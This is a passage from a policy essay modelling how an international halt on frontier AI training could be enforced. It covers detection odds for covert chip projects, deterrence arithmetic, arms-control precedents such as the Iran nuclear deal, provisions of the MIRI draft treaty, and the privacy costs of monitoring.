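Allison and Herzog also model how new technology might change the odds of detecting a secret nuclear programme. They give one score to technologies that help a state to build a bomb in secret, such as 3D printing and AI advice, and another to technologies that help others to notice. The scores start at 20 and 50, so the detectors are 30 points ahead. If g is the hiders' score minus the detectors' score, the chance of detecting an attempt is

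0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4g))

When the detectors are ten points ahead, they catch 98% of attempts. They catch 55% when the scores are level and 12% when the hiders are ten points ahead. Most of the drop happens within a narrow range of score differences, so detection could look reliable for years and then fail quickly.

The hiders' score grows along a smooth S-shaped curve, because companies keep improving general-purpose technology for their own reasons. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments tend to upgrade their detection after a crisis, as they did after Iraq. In the ordinary case, the detectors gain five points in the third year and four in the seventh. The model also includes a crash programme, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the two scores.

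The table gives the average number of undetected attempts in ten years. In the last two columns, states become up to four times as likely to try once the hiders are far ahead.

| Doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Crash programme, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
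| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If hiding technology improves slowly, the detectors stay ahead for about six years even without the crash programme. If it improves at the fastest rate, the hiders overtake them after about 13 months, and the crash programme delays this by only four months. Allison and Herzog find that when hiding technology improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size.

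The model is meant to organise thinking, not to forecast, and many of its numbers were chosen because they seemed plausible. It assumes that ten states are capable of a secret attempt and that each has a 0.5% chance of starting one in a given year, which gives a worldwide rate of 5% a year. This is checked against the two new programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024, which give a rate of about 6% a year. That count leaves out undiscovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher. The model also leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which probably influence a state's decision to start a secret attempt more than technology does.

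By the formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would reduce the risk in the fastest scenarios by only about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape would fall from at most 90% to at most 85%. This doesn't fit their claim that the change would halve the risk.

The model also assumes that an attempt's chance of detection doesn't depend on how long it lasts, so it leaves out the advantage that a quick project has in a halt. It caps the hiders' score because even a state with perfect advice needs uranium or plutonium, in amounts that clever design can't reduce by much. The need for chips would similarly limit a covert AI project, but better algorithms would keep loosening that limit.

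## How much enforcement must grow, and what can limit it

During a long halt, cheating may become more tempting while covert projects become quicker to finish. The following invented case combines the two changes. The penalty stays at 90 and the cost of the project at 1, while the gain doubles every two years and the time a covert project needs falls from eight years to two. The deterrence condition gives the detection probability needed over the whole project, and the project's length then determines the probability needed each year.

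| Years into the halt | Gain | Project length | Detection needed over the project | Detection needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 years | 9% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 years | 17% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 40 | 3.2 years | 30% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 80 | 2 years | 46% | 27% |

The probability of detection over the whole project rises fivefold, but the yearly probability rises 23-fold. If both trends continued, enforcers would need a yearly detection probability of about 85% by the tenth year.

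The fall in project length is a fairly mild assumption. It fits a halt in which a research ban holds algorithmic progress to 1.44x a year, an eighth of the hidden chips fail or are found each year, and smugglers bring in no new ones. Without the ban, algorithmic progress would be 3x a year, and the project length would fall to two years after only 17 months.

### When the burden stays flat or falls

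The next table shows how the result for year six changes if algorithmic progress is slower or the hidden stock shrinks faster. The last column assumes that the gain never grows.

| Assumption | Project length in year six | Yearly detection needed, gain of 80 | Yearly detection needed, gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 years | 27% | 4.6% |
| Algorithmic progress of 1.2x a year | 6 years | 9.9% | 1.6% |
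| Hidden stock shrinks by 31% a year, offsetting better algorithms | 8 years | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| Hidden stock shrinks by 40% a year | 19 years | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Enforcement can stay at its original level if the gain from cheating is constant and hidden chips disappear as fast as algorithms improve. It can fall if chips disappear faster. But if the gain rises to 80, enforcers need almost three times their original chance of detection, even if 40% of the hidden chips disappear each year. To keep the required chance at its original level, the hidden stock would have to shrink by nearly half every year, from 100,000 chips to about 1,700 after six years.

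Enforcers can't offset a rising gain from cheating by finding a few more chips. If projects still took eight years, the growth in the gain alone would raise the yearly requirement from 1.2% to 7.5%.

### Why effort may grow faster than detection

A 23-fold increase in the chance of detection probably takes more than 23 times the effort. Suppose each search team has a 0.1% chance of finding a given project in a year, independently of the others. Twelve teams together have about a 1.2% chance, but a 27% chance takes 312 teams, because with more teams it is more likely that several find the same project.

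The project also shrinks, and by year six of the original example it has fewer than half the chips it started with. If this halves each team's chance of finding it, enforcers need about 625 teams, more than fifty times as many as at the start.

Real searches may give even worse returns, because enforcers find the large data centres first and small ones are much harder to detect. Cheats can also respond to more intensive searches by spending more on hiding, as sellers of illegal goods do.

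The MIRI draft caps short-notice inspections at 20 a year in any one country, and only a unanimous Executive Council can raise the cap. Either founding member could therefore block an increase that its own cheating had made necessary.

Some enforcement should get easier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop security features that would let enforcers monitor chips remotely, even if a capable state tried to defeat them. They think fitting these features to existing chips might take another year or two. Inspectors could then spend less time in registered data centres and more time looking for hidden ones.

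### Why agreements that demand more need more enforcement

Governments might mostly keep their word without stronger enforcement. Some scholars of international law have found that states usually comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They blame most violations on vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They prefer help and openness to punishment, which is costly and may wreck future cooperation.

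In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states' good record of complying with treaties is misleading because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes despite rehearsing less, because it has switched to easier pieces. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

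In one model of a trade treaty, two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on cuts deeper than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues find few unenforced agreements that require states to change their behavior much. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let other parts of the arsenals grow. Most cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, so its good compliance record is less encouraging for a halt than it looks. When trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic.

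The treaties that cut American and Soviet missiles at the end of the Cold War are exceptions, because they were deep but had no special provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows how many missiles it would have kept without the treaties. That may be right, but it also shows how hard their theory is to test.

A halt would be deep from the start, meaning that it would require states to do something very different from what they would do without it. It would also get deeper every year without any amendment, because the AI that states would otherwise have built would move further beyond the limit. A 5% tariff cut, by contrast, stays at 5% unless states change it. If Downs and colleagues are right that deeper agreements need stronger punishments, a punishment that protects a halt in its first year may be too weak in its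 tenth. Plan A would probably deepen more slowly, because its limit on capability rises.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Stricter inspections can deter cheating but also make governments unwilling to join. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned to attack or start an arms race. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely accept.

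Without that security problem, a deal would always be possible in the model, because inspectors could respond to any temptation to cheat by looking more closely. The problem leaves less room for agreement when a secret effort can succeed faster or would shift the balance of power more. Both happen in the six-year example. If governments could accept inspections that gave at most a 15% yearly chance of detection, the chance needed to sustain the halt would pass that limit during its fifth year.

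Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, and this failure contributed to the 2003 invasion.

They also argue that the great powers could limit large warships between the world wars because spies could count them, whereas limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections. But Downs and colleagues cite research showing that Japan systematically broke the naval limits and that the United States failed to detect most of the violations. Spying may have been reliable enough for governments to sign the agreement but not to enforce it.

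An AI halt is hard to verify because chips look the same whether they are doing permitted or forbidden work, and inspecting them can expose military secrets. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites, though its drafters accept that other countries might find this unfair.

Another approach is to inspect chip factories, which governments may find easier to accept than inspections of every building that could hold a small cluster. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difference between two possible nuclear bans. A ban on making bomb material needs less intrusive inspections than a ban on turning it into weapons, because only a few large plants make the material, while a state could build the weapons at many military bases. Inspecting chip factories would not deal with chips that are already hidden, however.

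### Slowing research and removing chips

Banning research is the most direct way to keep covert projects slow. In the six-year example, the ban delays the two-year project by more than four and a half years. But the MIRI draft would forbid people to do, fund, publish or teach banned research, a heavy restriction on science and speech.

Scher and colleagues cite American law as a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret even when private citizens produce it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

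Governments can also pay researchers to do something else. From 1994, an international centre found peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would be less likely to sell their skills. MIRI proposes funded places in safer research for people who used to develop AI, which would also make them more expensive for a covert project to hire. Such offers won't attract someone who thinks the forbidden work is important.

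If a state scraps its registered chips, it can no longer expel the inspectors and use those chips for a large training run, but this does not slow a project that already relies on hidden chips. Closing chip factories prevents new chips from being diverted, but does not stop the hidden ones from running. Both measures also take away useful AI services, and both gradually lose their benefit as algorithms improve.

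Under a milder option in the draft, the Executive Council may limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Countries could replace old chips and expand a little, but couldn't build up a large reserve. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If monitoring failed more widely, the drafters would consider ending production altogether.

### Keeping useful AI and sharing its benefits

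States have more to lose by cheating if a halt leaves them with something valuable. In year six of the original example, doubling the penalty to 180 lowers the yearly detection enforcers need from 27% to 17%. The extra 90 could come from benefits a cheat would forfeit rather than from heavier sanctions. Halving the gain from cheating has almost the same effect, lowering the requirement to 16%.

Under MIRI's proposal, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Small countries might otherwise hesitate to join, because monitoring costs them more relative to their economies. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the halt.

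The drawback of this approach is that it leaves many chips and capable models in use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a similar dilemma in arms control generally, where states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Permitted models could also help a covert project with its research. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing AI didn't obviously seem capable enough for that to matter much, but that was more than a year ago, and models have improved considerably since. Scher and colleagues also warn that inspectors would find it much harder to check what an existing model is doing than whether someone is training a new one.

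### Informants and a supervised research project

Whistleblowers could replace much of the searching. If each insider again has a 0.1% yearly chance of talking, 312 insiders are as likely to expose cheating as 312 search teams. If rewards and asylum doubled that chance, 156 insiders would be enough.

The draft would protect employees, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives put at risk by a disclosure. It would also cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations. Rewards may attract false accusations, which use up inspectors' time and goodwill between governments. Informants may also be of little help in a closed state, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

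A supervised "shadow" project would help enforcers decide how hard to search by measuring how fast covert methods improve. If they don't know whether the rate is 1.2x or 1.44x a year, they have to plan for the faster one, which in year six requires a 27% yearly chance of detection. If they could establish that the rate was 1.2x, a 9.9% chance would be enough. This could avoid a great deal of intrusive inspection, as long as the project's discoveries didn't leak.

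The MIRI draft has a safer but weaker substitute. To track any algorithmic progress made despite the ban, its technical body would test models trained in the monitored band. But developers in that band may use only approved methods, so the tests would probably reveal little about techniques that a covert project had kept secret.

### Limits based on breakout time

The draft's limits are fixed numbers that enforcers can revise. Some supporters of a pause would instead set limits by breakout time, to keep even a well-equipped violator at least two or three years from a dangerous capability. If better methods shortened that time, governments would have to permit fewer chips or withdraw some permitted models.

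Enforcers need time to respond as well as to search, and this delay matters more when projects are short. If confirming and stopping a project takes a year, enforcers must detect a two-year project within its first year. That raises the detection rate needed in year six of the example from 27% to 46%, but raises the rate needed against the eight-year project at the start only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

The model is the July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. Before the deal, Iran was an estimated two to three months from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The negotiators wanted to lengthen that to at least a year, so that other countries would have time to respond if Iran broke the deal's limits. The deal capped Iran's working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), its stock of enriched uranium and the level of enrichment, and it gave inspectors wide access.

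The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. President Trump complained that it was too weak and that its main restrictions would expire. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, by 2021. Its breakout time eventually fell to a week or two. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September, and Iran declared the deal over in October.

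The breakout limit worked until one of the parties left. A breakout limit for AI could fail the same way, and it would also be harder to calculate, because a capable model can help its owner build the next one, while a stock of enriched uranium doesn't help anyone design better centrifuges. Supporters ask for an estimated breakout time of two or three years partly in case the true time is only one year.

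The limit on chips would also have to be very strict. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^28 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions about the H100, a country with 400,000 of them would need two years to train it. After six years of algorithmic progress at 1.44x a year, keeping that two-year margin would mean limiting the country to about 44,000. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a limit like this would probably close most large AI data centres, unless inspectors could make sure that the chips couldn't work together on training.

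Somebody also has to decide when a breakout has begun. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose their own. A critic of the plan pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether AI had become dangerous. The critic also objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the two sides start destroying computing power. A co-author of the plan replied that openness about research would still be an improvement on the present, and invited better proposals.

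### Planned reviews and exits

Reviews let enforcers tighten a limit before it fails, or relax it if safety research goes well. The draft's conferences, held every three years, would be too slow to respond to a sudden advance in algorithms, so the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightened the draft's registration rule to close a gap.

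As a fixed end date approaches, members have less future cooperation to lose, a drawback that critics of the Iran deal would recognise. In the earlier cartel example, cooperation worth 10 a year was worth 90 if it lasted indefinitely. With only three years left, it is worth about 24. The gain from cheating would then have to fall from 40 to about 12 to keep the required detection probability at 30%. The gain may well fall, because the cheat's lead gets shorter too, but it may not fall fast enough.

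An exit that depends on agreed conditions avoids this countdown, but governments may disagree about whether safety research has succeeded, and a country that wants to restart AI development has a reason to claim that it has succeeded. Changes of government add to the uncertainty, but according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. A regular review would give new leaders an occasion to renegotiate instead of withdrawing.

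### When enforcement reaches ordinary computers and researchers

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents spares nearly all private owners. The drafters wanted it high enough that ordinary people wouldn't break the rules by accident, and they chose not to require registration of every chip. But if enforcers kept lowering the limit to offset better algorithms, it would fall to the capacity of a home computer after 11 to 14 years of progress at 1.44x a year, assuming that an H100 has three to ten times that capacity. Without a research ban, at 3x a year, it would take about four years.

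At that point, an owner could do as much with one home computer as a 16-chip cluster allowed when the halt began, though this wouldn't mean the computer could train a superintelligence. Enforcers might accept the extra risk, since the alternative is to monitor machines on which people write letters, keep medical records and organise politically.

Scher and colleagues object on moral grounds to monitoring consumer computers. This is one of their main reasons for banning research, because a ban would let enforcers watch a limited number of specialists and leave everyone else's computers alone.

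That number could grow too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ about a million, though most of them don't do crucial research. Millions of people know at least the basics of AI. The draft would allow interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and permanent auditors in some organisations. These measures are easier to justify for a few hundred specialists than for everyone who has studied machine learning.

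Small teams are especially hard to police. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large research effort, but a few people working on a different approach to AI might need only common hardware. To find every such group, enforcers would have to watch many people who had no connection with the AI industry when the halt began.

### The risk of abuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of chips and lists of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they suggest shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and openness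 about how officials use them.

This is a strong argument for a halt that mostly inspects data centres. It is weaker for one that monitors home computers, because that halt would itself give governments much of the power over private life that critics fear. Supporters of such a halt would need to compare it with a looser halt as well as with an unrestricted race.

Plan A doesn't stop AI development, but a critic raised the related objection that governments would have physical access to nearly all AI use, in a society where people relied on AI for business, engineering and politics. The plan guarantees full privacy only for consumer services running on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It caps services with a partial guarantee at 100 million H100-equivalents and those with no guarantee at 100 billion. The critic also noted that the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving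 the deal, but nothing similar to make them respect privacy.

The author who replied said that Plan A would still work with far more private computing, and that it would spread advanced AI over more companies and countries than most other plans. The author thought only the harsher Plan S might plausibly carry less risk of surveillance. Another participant doubted that any of this would bind the people in charge. The participant argued that every plan that spreads power has a nearly identical version that concentrates it in the hands of those who carry out the plan, who would have good reason to choose that version.

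The MIRI draft has a similar weakness. Its 30-day emergency rule lets one official widen the research ban and lower the limit on unregistered chips, which loosens the narrow limits on power meant to prevent abuse.
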